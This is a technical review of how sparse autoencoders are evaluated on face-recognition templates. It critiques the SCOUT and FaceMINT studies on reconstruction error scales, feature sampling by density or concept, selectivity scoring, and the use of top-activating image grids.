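Dividing the autoencoder's squared error by the error from always outputting the average template gives a score of 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for an autoencoder that does no better than the average. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* reports its errors this way. For 512-coordinate templates of length one whose average is near zero, always outputting the average gives an error of about 1/512, or 0.002, per coordinate. An error of 0.0008 per coordinate therefore scores about 0.4.

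The lack of a common scale also makes a comparison in the SCOUT paper unreliable. The paper lists FaceMINT's AdaFace autoencoder with an error of 0.0003 and a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Judged by error, FaceMINT is less than three times as accurate as SCOUT, but the similarities imply a thousandfold difference, because FaceMINT's copies miss about 0.04% of the squared length and SCOUT's miss 40%. The FaceMINT errors must be on another scale, either because the templates were longer or because the team summed over coordinates instead of averaging.

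If a few directions account for most of the variance, an autoencoder can leave little of it unexplained and still reconstruct the other directions poorly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance. Almost all of that variance lies along one direction, and the autoencoders leave 33% of the rest unexplained. Face templates have a milder version of the problem. In the network that Parde and colleagues studied, gender explained an average of 0.45% of the variance in each coordinate. An autoencoder could lose gender completely and the share of variance it leaves unexplained would rise by less than half a percentage point.

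### What SCOUT leaves unexplained

Todorov and colleagues accept less faithful copies than FaceMINT's because they want "a sparse feature dictionary for concept discovery". This is a reasonable defence of their features, because one that activates on bald people and few others is a good baldness feature regardless of what the other 8,191 do. They also edit a template by adding a dictionary vector to the original rather than the copy, so the edit loses nothing from the original.

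The defence does not cover claims about the whole template. If a search finds no feature for a concept, that concept may still be in the missing 31 to 41%. The active features also cannot fully explain why two faces match. The missing parts of two ADA-iR50 templates could alone contribute up to 0.40 to the pair's cosine similarity, more than the 0.25 that Rot and colleagues give as the recognition threshold for their AdaFace model.

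Part of the gap arises because SCOUT allows only 32 active features for an embedding of 512 numbers. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) allowed 16 active features for embeddings of satellite images. Its best autoencoders left 2.7% of the variance unexplained for embeddings of 64 numbers and 8.4% for embeddings of 128. Increasing the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 features changed these figures by less than one percentage point, so the number of active features mattered far more than the size of the dictionary.

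They also provide two baselines for judging such a figure. On the 64-number embeddings, PCA with 16 components left 30% unexplained, and an SAE with random, untrained dictionary vectors left 22%. Neither face study reports the error of PCA with as many components as its SAE has active features, although the calculation takes minutes on stored templates. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much of SCOUT's 59 to 69% comes from a well-trained dictionary.

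### FaceMINT's grid search as a diagnostic

Rot and colleagues publish results for every setting they tried, including the ones that failed. The failed settings help readers interpret the errors in the table.

With the heaviest sparsity penalties, L0 fell to zero and the SAE returned nearly the same template for every face. The errors in these runs, between 0.91 and 0.95, provide a baseline for judging the errors in the other runs. In one of these runs, 99.86% of the features still counted as alive, because the team counts any feature that activated at least once during training. A high percentage of live features is therefore not evidence that the SAE is using its dictionary.

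The TopK runs show how the error falls as the number of active features rises:

| Active features (k) | SwinFace error | SwinFace alive | AdaFace error | AdaFace alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1704 | 52.5% | 0.2189 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.0605 | 0.44% | 0.1485 | 97.2% |
| 200 | 0.0000 | 94.2% | 0.0961 | 84.6% |
| 300 | 0.0000 | 96.0% | 0.0304 | 93.6% |
| 400 | 0.0000 | 96.2% | 0.0003 | 99.0% |
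| 500 | 0.0000 | 87.6% | 0.0000 | 98.7% |

At k = 50, the autoencoder fails to reconstruct about 19% of the SwinFace signal and 24% of the AdaFace signal. At k = 100, the SwinFace error of 0.06 falls between those of the neighbouring runs, so it does not reveal that only 0.44% of the dictionary is alive, or about 288 of 65,536 features. Since each face activates 100 of them, the average live feature responds to about a third of all faces, which is far too many for a specific concept. The runs at k = 50 and k = 200 kept far more features alive, so the most likely cause is a bad training run, and the sensible response is to train again with a different random seed.

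Reconstructing a template almost perfectly takes about 200 active features for SwinFace and about 400 for AdaFace. The L1 autoencoders level off at similar numbers, 205 and 406. One explanation is that each model's templates vary in only about that many independent directions. If so, these autoencoders have the problem Gao and colleagues warned about, in which enough features are active to make reconstruction trivial. Rot's team say their autoencoders capture effectively all the information in the templates. The reconstruction errors support this, but they don't show that the features are meaningful.

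FaceMINT's grid also doesn't show how its features would change with about 32 active at a time, as in SCOUT, because no run averaged between three and 50. The smallest k is 50. In the gated autoencoder for AdaFace, raising the penalty λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ cut the number of active features from 241 to zero. Only two JumpReLU runs averaged between zero and 50 active features, with three for SwinFace and one for AdaFace.

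### Are 941 active features still sparse?

The JumpReLU autoencoder that Rot and colleagues chose for AdaFace activates 941 features for a template of 512 numbers, so the sparse representation has more nonzero values than the original. The next lighter penalty in the grid, λ = 10⁻⁹, gave a lower error with 660 active features, so the choice is hard to understand.

The number of active features also barely changes from face to face. In three sets of photographs, of older men with beards, people in baseball caps and women with a bindi, the count was 942 with a standard deviation of one or less. JumpReLU does not fix the count. If the 65,536 features were each active on about 1.4% of faces, independently of one another, the count would typically vary by about 30. The much smaller variation suggests that roughly 940 features are active on every face and only a handful switch on and off. Rot's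 team do not draw this conclusion, and a list of how often each feature activates would confirm or refute it. The gated autoencoder for SwinFace shows a similar pattern, with 302 active features and a standard deviation of 2.

A JumpReLU feature that never switches off is a weighted sum of the template's coordinates plus a constant. About 940 such sums are more than enough to reproduce the template's 512 coordinates exactly. The near-perfect reconstruction could come almost entirely from these always-on features, which would work much like the original coordinates. The few features that switch on and off could still be readable, and seven of the eight AdaFace features that Rot's team named come from this autoencoder. In that case, we couldn't use the autoencoder's low error to judge those seven.

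Features that are active on most inputs are not always faults. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that some of these features in language models track a word's position in the text or its part of speech. The dense features often came in pairs with opposite directions. When the researchers removed the directions these features covered and trained new autoencoders, fewer dense features appeared, so the features reflected something in the language model. It is unknown whether the same holds for faces.

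### Trading fidelity for sparsity

Allowing more features to be active at once gives better copies of the embeddings but often makes the features less readable. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* measured both effects for text. In an intruder test like Faruqui's, a language model had to pick out which of ten passages did not activate a feature, so guessing would score 10%. As k, the number of active features, rose from 32 to 128, the share the copies left unexplained fell from 19% to 11%, but the model's accuracy fell from 86% to 76%.

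This seems to favour a small k, but too small a k can make the SAE combine features that tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only five at a time. Its error was 2.73, while a dictionary of the 50 true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. The wrong features had the lower error because each one covered parts of several true features. Most bearded faces are male, so if k is too small, a beard vector may include part of the direction for "male". Too large a k also mixed features, but the SAE still learned many of the correct ones. It learned the right dictionary when k started too high and was lowered during training, but not when k started too low and was raised to 11.

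To find the right L0, they use the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary vectors, which was lowest when L0 was correct. Todorov and colleagues report averages of 0.045 to 0.058 for SCOUT and take them as a sign of a diverse dictionary without redundancy. But they report only one k per recognition model, so their results don't show where the minimum lies. The value means little by itself, since random directions in 512 dimensions average 0.035. The average is also insensitive to duplicates. A dictionary of 8,192 vectors has 33.5 million pairs, so if every vector had one exact twin, the average would rise by only about 0.0001.

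Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give a more direct reason for caution about SCOUT. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, with an average of 20 active in each vector. A BatchTopK autoencoder, the type SCOUT uses, explained about 71% of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. SCOUT's autoencoders explain a similar share of the variance. The synthetic data had twice as many features per dimension as SCOUT's dictionary, and real templates may be easier to decompose. Still, a SCOUT-like dictionary is more likely to miss rare concepts than common ones.

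Embedding models whose autoencoders reconstruct embeddings more accurately don't reliably have more readable features either. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) finds that reconstruction quality cannot explain why people understand the features of some vision models better than those of others.

### Does the copy still match the right person?

Face templates are used to identify people, so the most relevant check is to replace the stored templates with the SAE's reconstructions and rerun the recognition test. Neither face study does this. Todorov and colleagues test matching after edits, but they edit the original templates, which still contain everything the SAE leaves out.

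The effect on recognition is fairly predictable for FaceMINT. A cosine similarity of 0.9998 is an angle of about one degree, so replacing both templates in a typical pair with their reconstructions changes the angle between them by little more than two degrees. SCOUT's reconstructions are off by 34 to 40 degrees, and the effect depends on what information the SAE drops. Many people will no longer match their own photographs if it mostly drops what distinguishes one person from another, but recognition may hardly suffer if it drops noise.

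Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LISE*, ran this check for voices. Their method is not an SAE, but it rebuilds each speaker embedding from 35 components. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. With the rebuilt embeddings, it rose from 2.30% to 3.08% for one speaker recognition model and from 1.80% to 2.10% for another. They call the loss negligible, though the first model's error rate rose by a third. PCA with 35 components did about as well on the first model, at 3.02%, but listeners found its components much harder to tell apart, so passing a matching test doesn't guarantee readable features.

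For faces, the test would use the LFW pairs and the same 1% false acceptance rate. It should include one run with the original threshold and another with a threshold recalculated for the reconstructed embeddings, because reconstruction also changes the similarities between embeddings of different people.

Researchers want to read more than identity from a template, so the copies also need a test for attributes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports such a test for medical scans, with anatomy classification as the task. The best sparse codes retained 90% of the original score for one embedding model and 93% for the other. The autoencoders rebuilt the second model's embeddings less accurately, so reconstruction error was a poor guide to what the codes had kept.

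A researcher could train one classifier to detect eyeglasses from the original face templates, another from the SAE's reconstructions and a third from the reconstruction errors, x − x̂. If the third classifier succeeds, the templates hold information about eyeglasses that the SAE has not captured, even if the images that most activate its eyeglasses feature all show glasses.

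## Choosing which features to inspect

A person looking at one feature a minute would need almost 1,100 hours to inspect all 65,536 features of one FaceMINT autoencoder, and Rot and colleagues compared eight such autoencoders. Researchers therefore inspect a small selection. They can pick features by how often they are active, by whether they respond to a chosen concept, or by how much they affect the model's output.

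How researchers choose features limits the conclusions they can draw. They can use a random sample to estimate the share of features that people can interpret. Searching for baldness can show that a baldness feature exists, but it provides no information about the rest of the dictionary. To explain why the model accepted or rejected a face, researchers need to measure how the features affect that decision.

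### Selecting by density

Rot and colleagues started by plotting a histogram of the densities of their autoencoders' features, where a feature's density is the fraction of images on which it is active. The horizontal axis is logarithmic because densities range from about one image in a million to every image. For comparison, they made the same plot for the original coordinates and for PCA components, counting a value as active if it exceeded a threshold. Almost all of these coordinates and components were active on about half the images.

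That result is almost automatic, because a coordinate whose values spread evenly around zero is positive half the time, whatever it encodes. The lower densities of SAE features are not evidence that the features are readable either, because training forces most activations to zero.

The histograms are more useful for sorting the features. In the gated autoencoders, the features formed two clusters. Features in the smaller, dense cluster were active about as often as the original coordinates, while those in the sparse cluster were active on only 10 to 100 images on average. Glint360K has about 360,000 people, with an average of 47 images each, so a sparse feature is often active on no more images than the dataset has of one person. Rot's team found that most sparse features were active on too few images to interpret, except for those that stood for one person. For features active on over 10%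 of the dataset, even the top-activating images included many distractors, and the team saw no pattern in the overwhelming majority of the features they inspected in this group.

They therefore sampled from the range in between, with densities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, or 170 to 17,000 of 17 million images. They drew 200 features from each autoencoder and rejected any that responded to only one person.

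A random sample like this can be used to estimate the share of features that are readable. If 20 of the 200 features were readable, the share for the whole band would probably be between 7% and 15%. But Rot and colleagues do not report how many of the sampled features were readable, only that "relatively few" features have readily apparent interpretations. They present 16 named features as examples. If all 16 came from samples of 200 for each of the eight autoencoders, at least 1% of the sampled features were readable. Seven of the 16 came from the JumpReLU autoencoder for AdaFace, and none came from the two L1 autoencoders.

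Rejecting single-person features suits Rot's team, who wanted features that generalise, but it also changes what the rate would mean. A recognition model is meant to tell people apart, and a feature for one person may reflect that purpose well. Without the number of rejected features, readers can't tell what share of the dictionary they make up.

### What the density band leaves out

FaceMINT's TopK autoencoder on AdaFace has a mean density (L0 divided by the dictionary size) of 400/65,536, or 0.6%, which is six times the upper limit of the band.

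The features in the band can also account for very little of a face. If every one of the 65,536 features had a density of 0.1%, they would supply only 66 active features per face. The other 334 have to come from features above the band. The limit is lower still for autoencoders with many dead features:

| Model | SAE type | Active features per face | Most from features at or below 0.1% density | Smallest possible share above the band |
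|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinFace | L1 | 206 | 42 | 80% |
| SwinFace | Gated | 301 | 51 | 83% |
| SwinFace | TopK | 200 | 62 | 69% |
| SwinFace | JumpReLU | 245 | 10 | 96% |
| AdaFace | L1 | 445 | 62 | 86% |
| AdaFace | Gated | 342 | 63 | 82% |
| AdaFace | TopK | 400 | 65 | 84% |
| AdaFace | JumpReLU | 941 | 44 | 95% |

So in all eight autoencoders, most of the features active on a given face were never candidates for inspection. The true shares are probably higher than these minimums. In the gated autoencoders, almost none of the features active on a typical face come from the sparse cluster, because each sparse feature is active on so few images. About 680 dense features, each active on half the images, would account for nearly all of the 342 active features in the gated AdaFace autoencoder.

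The "share of readable features" can therefore mean the share of the whole dictionary or the share of the features active on a typical face, which is the figure needed to explain individual faces. Suppose 60,000 features in a dictionary lie in the band and have an average density of 0.05%, so that they supply 30 of the 400 features active on a face. If a fifth of them are readable and no other feature is, then 18% of the dictionary is readable, but only 6 of the 400 features active on a typical face are, or 1.5%.

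The band also excludes any feature that is active on every image of a common concept. If 5% of the photographs, or 850,000 images, show eyeglasses, a feature active on all of them would have a density fifty times the upper limit. The "Eyeglasses" feature that Rot's team found in the band can be active on at most 17,000 images, or 2% of the photographs with eyeglasses. It may respond to one style of glasses, or only to very clear cases, so the label may be too broad.

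For FaceMINT, Rot's team judged the features active on more than 10% of images and sampled those active on less than 0.1%, but did not examine the range between. The features in Todorov and colleagues' SCOUT fall within that range on average, with a mean density of 0.4%. To pass SCOUT's later check, a feature needs up to 10,000 top-activating images of different people, so a feature with a full set is active on at least 0.06% of the dataset. SCOUT's readable features are therefore near the top of FaceMINT's band below 0.1%, or above it. The two dictionaries differ too much for a direct comparison, but there is no good reason to assume that features become unreadable at 0.1%.

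Even the densest features may look unreadable only because top-activating images are a poor way to read them. A feature that tracks head angle in every photograph, for example, might have top images that share nothing obvious to a viewer looking for beards and hats. Sun and colleagues recognised their position-tracking features by correlating them with measured properties, such as the distance from the last full stop. For faces, each dense feature could be correlated with head angle, brightness or estimated age. However, Sun's team explained less than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

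A better sampling plan would divide the whole range of densities into bands and draw, say, 50 features from each. Averaging the bands' results, weighted by the number of features in each band, gives the share of the dictionary that is readable. Weighting by each band's total density instead gives the readable share of the features active on a typical face.

### Selecting by concept

Todorov and colleagues start from a phrase instead. For baldness, they use CLIP to score every training image against three positive prompts, including "bald person", and three negative ones, including "thick hair". The 1,024 highest-scoring images become the positive set and the 1,024 lowest-scoring the negative set. Each feature then gets a selectivity score:

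S = r⁺ − r⁻

Here r⁺ is the share of positive images on which the feature is active, and r⁻ is the share of negative ones. A score of 1 means the feature is active on every positive image and no negative one, and a score near 0 means it doesn't distinguish positive images from negative ones. SCOUT keeps the ten highest-scoring features for each concept and discards those whose top-activating images mostly don't match the phrase. The whole procedure, including later tests, takes less than five minutes per concept.

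Suppose a feature is active on 700 of the positive images and 50 of the negative ones. Its selectivity is 0.68 − 0.05 = 0.63, which looks strong. But the two sets are equal in size, while most faces in the dataset are not bald. If a fraction p of all faces show the concept, the share of activations that are correct is

p r⁺ / (p r⁺ + (1 − p) r⁻).

With p = 1%, there are 170,000 bald faces among the 17 million, and the feature is active on about 116,000 of them. It is also active on about 822,000 of the others. Only 12% of its activations are correct. A feature that misses more bald people but makes fewer mistakes can do much better:

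| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Active on positive images | 700 of 1,024 | 400 of 1,024 |
| Active on negative images | 50 of 1,024 | 1 of 1,024 |
| Selectivity | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Correct activations if 1% of faces show the concept | 12% | 80% |

Selectivity ranks feature A first because it weights a missed bald person and a false alarm equally. For a rare concept, false alarms matter far more, since many more faces can cause them. Feature A could still be useful, because its strongest activations might all be on bald people. Selectivity would not show this, since it depends only on whether the feature is active.

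The calculation also assumes that the negative images resemble ordinary faces without the concept, but SCOUT takes them from the bottom of the ranking. For baldness, these are people with a lot of hair. The score therefore doesn't show how often the feature is active on receding hairlines, shaved heads or hats. Adding a set of randomly chosen faces would fix this with almost no extra work.

A successful search is evidence that the dictionary contains a feature associated with the concept. It doesn't show what fraction of features are readable, because the researcher looked only at the ten best matches out of 8,192. A failed search is hard to interpret, since CLIP may recognise the concept poorly, the autoencoder may have dropped it, or it may be split across several features. The search also misses any concept that nobody thought to enter.

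### False matches from searching thousands of features

When a researcher compares thousands of features with one concept, some will match by luck. More images reduce this problem. In the worst case, every feature is active on a random half of the faces and none is related to baldness. With only 20 positive and 20 negative images, the luckiest of 8,192 such features would typically reach a selectivity of about 0.6. With 1,024 of each, it would reach only about 0.08. A score of 0.63 in SCOUT is therefore not due to luck, provided the images are reasonably independent. Many photographs of the same few people would make the sets effectively smaller.

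Correlated attributes are a more serious problem, and adding more images doesn't solve it. Suppose 95% of the people in the bald set are men, compared with 30% in the thick-haired set. A feature active on every man and no woman would have a selectivity of 0.65 and outrank feature A. SCOUT's check of the top-activating images should remove such a feature, since most men aren't bald. The check would be less effective against a feature for elderly men, since many of them are bald. Choosing negative images with the same mix of ages and genders as the positive ones would address both cases.

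*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a search through language model features for the one that best predicted the labels in each of many text datasets. Some of the chosen features made sense. For example, the best feature for a dataset about whether historical figures were male responded to references to women. Others appeared unrelated to the meaning of their dataset.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical test to limit false matches. Enkhbayar took the 512 features with the highest average activation from a language model's dictionary of 32,768 and looked for those that help tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The test gives each feature an artificial copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the labels. A classifier receives both. If a feature is irrelevant,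 its copy is equally likely to get the larger weight, so the number of copies that outweigh their features by a wide margin estimates how many features outweigh their copies by chance. At the margin Enkhbayar used, 129 features outweighed their copies and at most 11 copies outweighed their features, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 10%.

The guarantee is only approximate here because the copies follow a bell-shaped distribution, while most SAE activations are zero. Enkhbayar also overstates his result when he describes the remaining 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations. A feature for French place names would fail a test about film reviews but still be interpretable. His results give another reason not to filter strictly by density, since the share of inputs that activated each of the ten strongest features ranged from 5% to 74%.

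### Selecting by effect on the output

A feature can be easy to read and make no difference to the model's decisions. To find the features that matter, a researcher can remove each one and measure how the output changes. In face recognition, the output is the similarity between two templates, x and y. Removing feature n from x means subtracting its dictionary vector dₙ, multiplied by its activation zₙ, and scaling the result back to length one:

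x′ = (x − zₙdₙ) / ‖x − zₙdₙ‖

A feature's effect on a pair of templates x and y is x·y − x′·y, where x′ is x with the feature removed, rescaled to unit length. Suppose the similarity is 0.40, the activation is 0.3, and the feature's dictionary vector has a dot product of 0.3 with x and 0.25 with y. Removing the feature lowers the dot product with y to 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.325. The edited template has a length of 0.954 before rescaling, so the new similarity is 0.325 / 0.954 = 0.341. With a threshold of 0.35, removing this feature would turn a match into a rejection. Averaging the size of each feature's effect over many pairs gives a ranking of the whole dictionary.

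Neither face study selects features this way. Todorov and colleagues measure how adding each dictionary vector to a template changes the error rate, but they use the result to check that edits preserve identity.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, apply the idea to CLIP, where the output is the similarity between an image and a phrase. They estimate the effect of removing a feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output, which avoids recomputing the output for each of 30,000 features. Removing features in order of estimated effect lowered the similarity much faster than removing them at random. The method found hundreds of features that nobody would have thought to search for, many of them linked to words with several meanings or to text visible in the image. It also showed that a skin-lesion classifier built on CLIP embeddings relied on the background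 of the photographs.

Important features also tended to be more readable than weak ones in Dreyer's study. Importance is therefore a good guide to which features are worth reading, but a sample chosen this way would overstate the share of the dictionary that is readable. The same caution applies to the average readability score that Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) calculate for vision autoencoders in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, because it covers only a subset of relevant features. They also found that established measures of interpretability correlated neither with one another nor with their own score, which they had validated in a user study. Choosing features with one of these measures may therefore produce a very different selection from choosing with another.

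A feature can affect a model's output even if its activations are hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues found a pair of dense features like this, and removing them changed the language model's confidence in its next word. Filtering by a density band or searching for a concept would have missed both features.

A feature can be active whenever a concept is present and still not matter to the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this on four language models. They fitted a line relating each feature to the model's output on ordinary text and used it to predict the effect of removing the feature. Among cases where removal had any effect, the line predicted the right sign in 17 to 35%, compared with 91 to 97% for gradient-based predictions. The line scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as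 wrong. It often predicted no change because it used only the last word of the prompt, while many features were active only on earlier words.

Face templates have no word positions, which removes that cause of error but leaves another. If two features are always active together and the output depends on only one of them, both look equally important in ordinary data, and you have to change them separately to find out which one matters. A beard feature and a feature for men could easily be such a pair. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a similar problem when researchers use features to change what a language model writes. Features chosen for their effect on the output worked much better than those whose activations best matched the concept.

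## Ranking the images that activate a feature

To find out what a chosen feature responds to, researchers look at the images that activate it most. Rot and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Run every image in the dataset through the recognition model and the SAE, and record the feature's activation.
2. Discard the images on which the activation is zero.
3. Sort the rest from the highest activation to the lowest.
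4. Lay out the top 256 images in a 16-by-16 grid, or all of them if there are fewer.
5. Check whether most of the images share a pattern.

Todorov and colleagues rank images in the same way but show only 16 per feature.

The share of a feature's activating images that a fixed-size grid shows varies widely with how often the feature is active. At the bottom of the density band that Rot's team sampled, a feature is active on about 170 images, and the grid shows all of them. At the top, a feature is active on 17,000 images, and the grid shows the strongest 1.5%. SCOUT's average feature is active on about 66,000 images, so 16 images are the strongest 0.02%.

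A template's length also affects its rank, because a template a third longer than another pointing in the same direction scores roughly a third higher. Among the baseball-cap photographs that Rot's team ran through AdaFace, the lengths averaged 19.1 with a standard deviation of 3.9. Since length correlates with photograph quality, sharp pictures probably rank higher in an AdaFace grid, and a judge may never see the blurred ones that also activate the feature. SCOUT avoids this problem because its templates all have length one.

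### Repeated people

Glint360K has many photographs of each person, and a recognition model gives them similar templates. If one of them strongly activates a feature, the others often do too. Rot and colleagues counted the people in the top 256 images of each feature they had named. These are half of their results:

| Feature | Different people | Most images of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Bald white men | 246 | 3 |
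| Mouth obstructed | 234 | 4 |
| Infants | 122 | 8 |
| Baseball caps | 108 | 61 |
| Dark hair | 71 | 106 |
| Older men, beards | 65 | 77 |
| Young male Asians | 50 | 47 |
| Bindi | 41 | 92 |

Photographs of one person share a hair colour, a skin tone and often a pair of glasses. If a feature responded to one dark-haired person and a few lookalikes, its grid would mostly show dark hair, and a judge could mistake an identity for an attribute. The majority rule doesn't prevent this, because one person supplies 106 of the 256 images for "Dark hair". If that person has dark hair, only 23 of the other 150 images need to show it to reach a majority of 129. Rot's team originally labelled this feature "Dark hair, background", and photographs of one person taken at the same event would also share a background.

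Repeated photographs of one person don't prove that a feature stands for that person. If a woman wears a bindi in all of her photographs, a bindi feature should activate strongly on all of them. The "Bald white men" grid doesn't have this ambiguity, because 246 people have little in common apart from the attribute.

Rot's team conclude that their features are only marginally more focused on identity than a random sample, because the top sets contain 144 people on average and the sets of minimally activating images contain 196. But the average for the top sets combines counts as different as 41 and 246. The minimal sets are also the wrong baseline. Glint360K contains about 360,000 people, so a random draw of 256 images should hardly ever show anyone twice. If everyone had the same number of photographs, about nine draws in ten would contain no repeats. One of the minimal sets has 25 images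 of a single person, so these sets can't be random samples. The top sets should instead be compared with a figure close to 256, and by that standard several of the named features are heavily concentrated on a few people.

Todorov and colleagues keep only one image per person, both in the 16 images they show and in the 10,000 they use to check a label. This is easy with a recognition dataset, which already records who is in each picture. An attribute shared by the 16 images is then much better evidence of what the feature represents, because 16 different people have it. But keeping one image per person can also hide a feature that stands for a single person. That person would appear once, followed by 15 lookalikes with much weaker activations, and readers might think the feature represents a type of face. Printing each image's activation and the number of photographs removed would reveal such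 a case.

With dozens of images per person, a researcher can also use the discarded photographs to compare the same woman with and without a bindi. If the feature is equally active in both cases, it is responding to something else about her.

### What to compare the top images with

Rot's team showed the 256 images that activate a feature least beside the 256 that activate it most, because the top images alone don't show what the feature ignores. For "Baseball caps", every top image shows a cap and no minimally activating image does. The minimally activating images for "Infants" contain no infants.

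This contrast is weaker than it looks because nearly all images tie for the lowest activation. SCOUT's average feature is exactly zero on 99.6% of the dataset, and the features Rot's team sampled are zero on at least 99.9%. Sorting cannot order millions of tied images, so which ones appear depends on how the software breaks ties. Rot's team describe the minimal sets as representative of the dataset. That fits the mix of ages and ethnicities they found, but not the repeated people. The repeats could occur if the software picks files stored next to each other. Drawing the images at random, one per person, would avoid the problem.

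If one image in 1,000 shows an infant, 77% of random sets of 256 images contain none, whatever the feature responds to. Even if the minimal set were properly random, its lack of infants would therefore be almost no evidence about the feature.

Near-misses are more informative. These are images that resemble the top ones but do not activate the feature. Suppose all the top images show baseball caps. The feature could respond to caps, to any headwear, to a shadow across the forehead or to a few particular people. Different inactive images rule out different explanations:

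| Image with zero activation | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|
| Random face | Any face |
| Person in a woollen hat | Any headwear |
| Bare head with a shaded forehead | A dark upper face |
| Person from the top images, without the cap | That person's identity |

The minimal set for "Older men, beards" happens to include older men without beards and younger men with beards, but no older men with beards. These near-misses suggest that neither age nor a beard is enough on its own to activate the feature. The absence of infants from the infant feature's minimal set can't show which attributes are insufficient to activate that feature.

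Researchers can also choose near-misses deliberately. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, examined an SAE feature from CLIP that responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach. The feature did not respond when they tried images of Machu Picchu and the Argentine flag, which counts against the labels "South America" and "national flags". Random photographs would probably not have tested either label.

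For faces, the nearest neighbours of a top image in template space are mostly other photographs of the same person, which makes them useful for the identity check. A general image embedding such as CLIP's is a better choice for finding similar scenes with different people, for example people wearing other kinds of hat.

An image that clearly fits the label but doesn't activate the feature shows that the label is too broad, or that another feature has absorbed some of the cases. For each language model feature it studied, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated ten new texts that should have activated the feature. Eight features with interpretability scores above 0.9 out of 1 were not activated by any of their ten texts. For three of these, the cause may be that the texts began with the relevant words. The other five show that a label can fit the known examples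 very well and still fail to predict new ones.

### Different datasets, different patterns

The top images also depend on which images the dataset contains. This concern comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, which studied single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron could appear to encode one simple concept when it encoded something far more complex, and its top sentences could suggest different concepts in different text collections.

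They trace the illusion partly to the collections, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. If a neuron responds to something broad, its top sentences show whichever part of it the collection happens to include. The other cause is that similar sentences lie close together in the embedding space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The team found the same illusion in linear combinations of neurons, which correspond to other directions in the space.

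Face templates should be especially prone to the geometric effect because training places each person's templates close together. The images furthest along a random direction would often include several photographs of the same person, which would look like a coherent group. A grid of images from a random direction is therefore a useful comparison for a feature's grid, but neither face study shows one.

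Stevens and colleagues found that this problem can also occur with SAE features, which could be less vulnerable than BERT's dense neurons because they are usually zero. They looked for a counterpart to CLIP's "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and found an SAE feature that was active on their Brazilian pictures. But in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the images that most activated this feature showed lamps. Someone who had seen only the Brazilian pictures would have mislabelled it.

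Both face studies rank images from Glint360K, the collection they used to train their autoencoders. Ranking images from a second collection would show whether the patterns hold elsewhere, but that collection has to be large. LFW is too small, because a feature in the density band that Rot's team sampled would be active on at most about 13 of its photographs, and often on none. In a collection of four million images, such a feature would be active on 40 to 4,000.

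### Below the top of the ranking

Top images may also be unrepresentative of the other images that activate the same feature. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this matters for ordinary neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. They then added up the size of these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most:

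| Images included | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top half | 77% |

Each of the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly matters about nine times as much as the average image, but 15 images are so few that together they account for almost none of what the neuron does. MILAN, an existing labelling method, uses exactly those 15. One neuron activated most strongly for snow and skiing, and less strongly for dog-like animals. Another responded to birds at every activation level, but to different types of bird at different levels.

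These percentages do not apply to SAE features, which contribute nothing on images where they are inactive. Still, SCOUT's 16 images are a tiny fraction of the images that activate an average feature, and the rest could show something else.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested SAE features from a small language model across their whole range of activations. They divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups, or deciles. Each intruder test combined four texts from one decile with one that did not activate the feature, so guessing would score 20%. People found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. A language model's accuracy was also lower on weak activations but remained well above guessing. For the most readable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the lower deciles.

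In a second test, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different activation decile. If a feature only marked whether one concept was present, nobody could tell which text was different. When four texts came from the top decile and one from the bottom, the language model Llama 3.1 70B picked the different one 51% of the time. When four came from a low decile and one from a high decile, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One explanation is that weakly activating texts vary so much that a strong example does not stand out among them.

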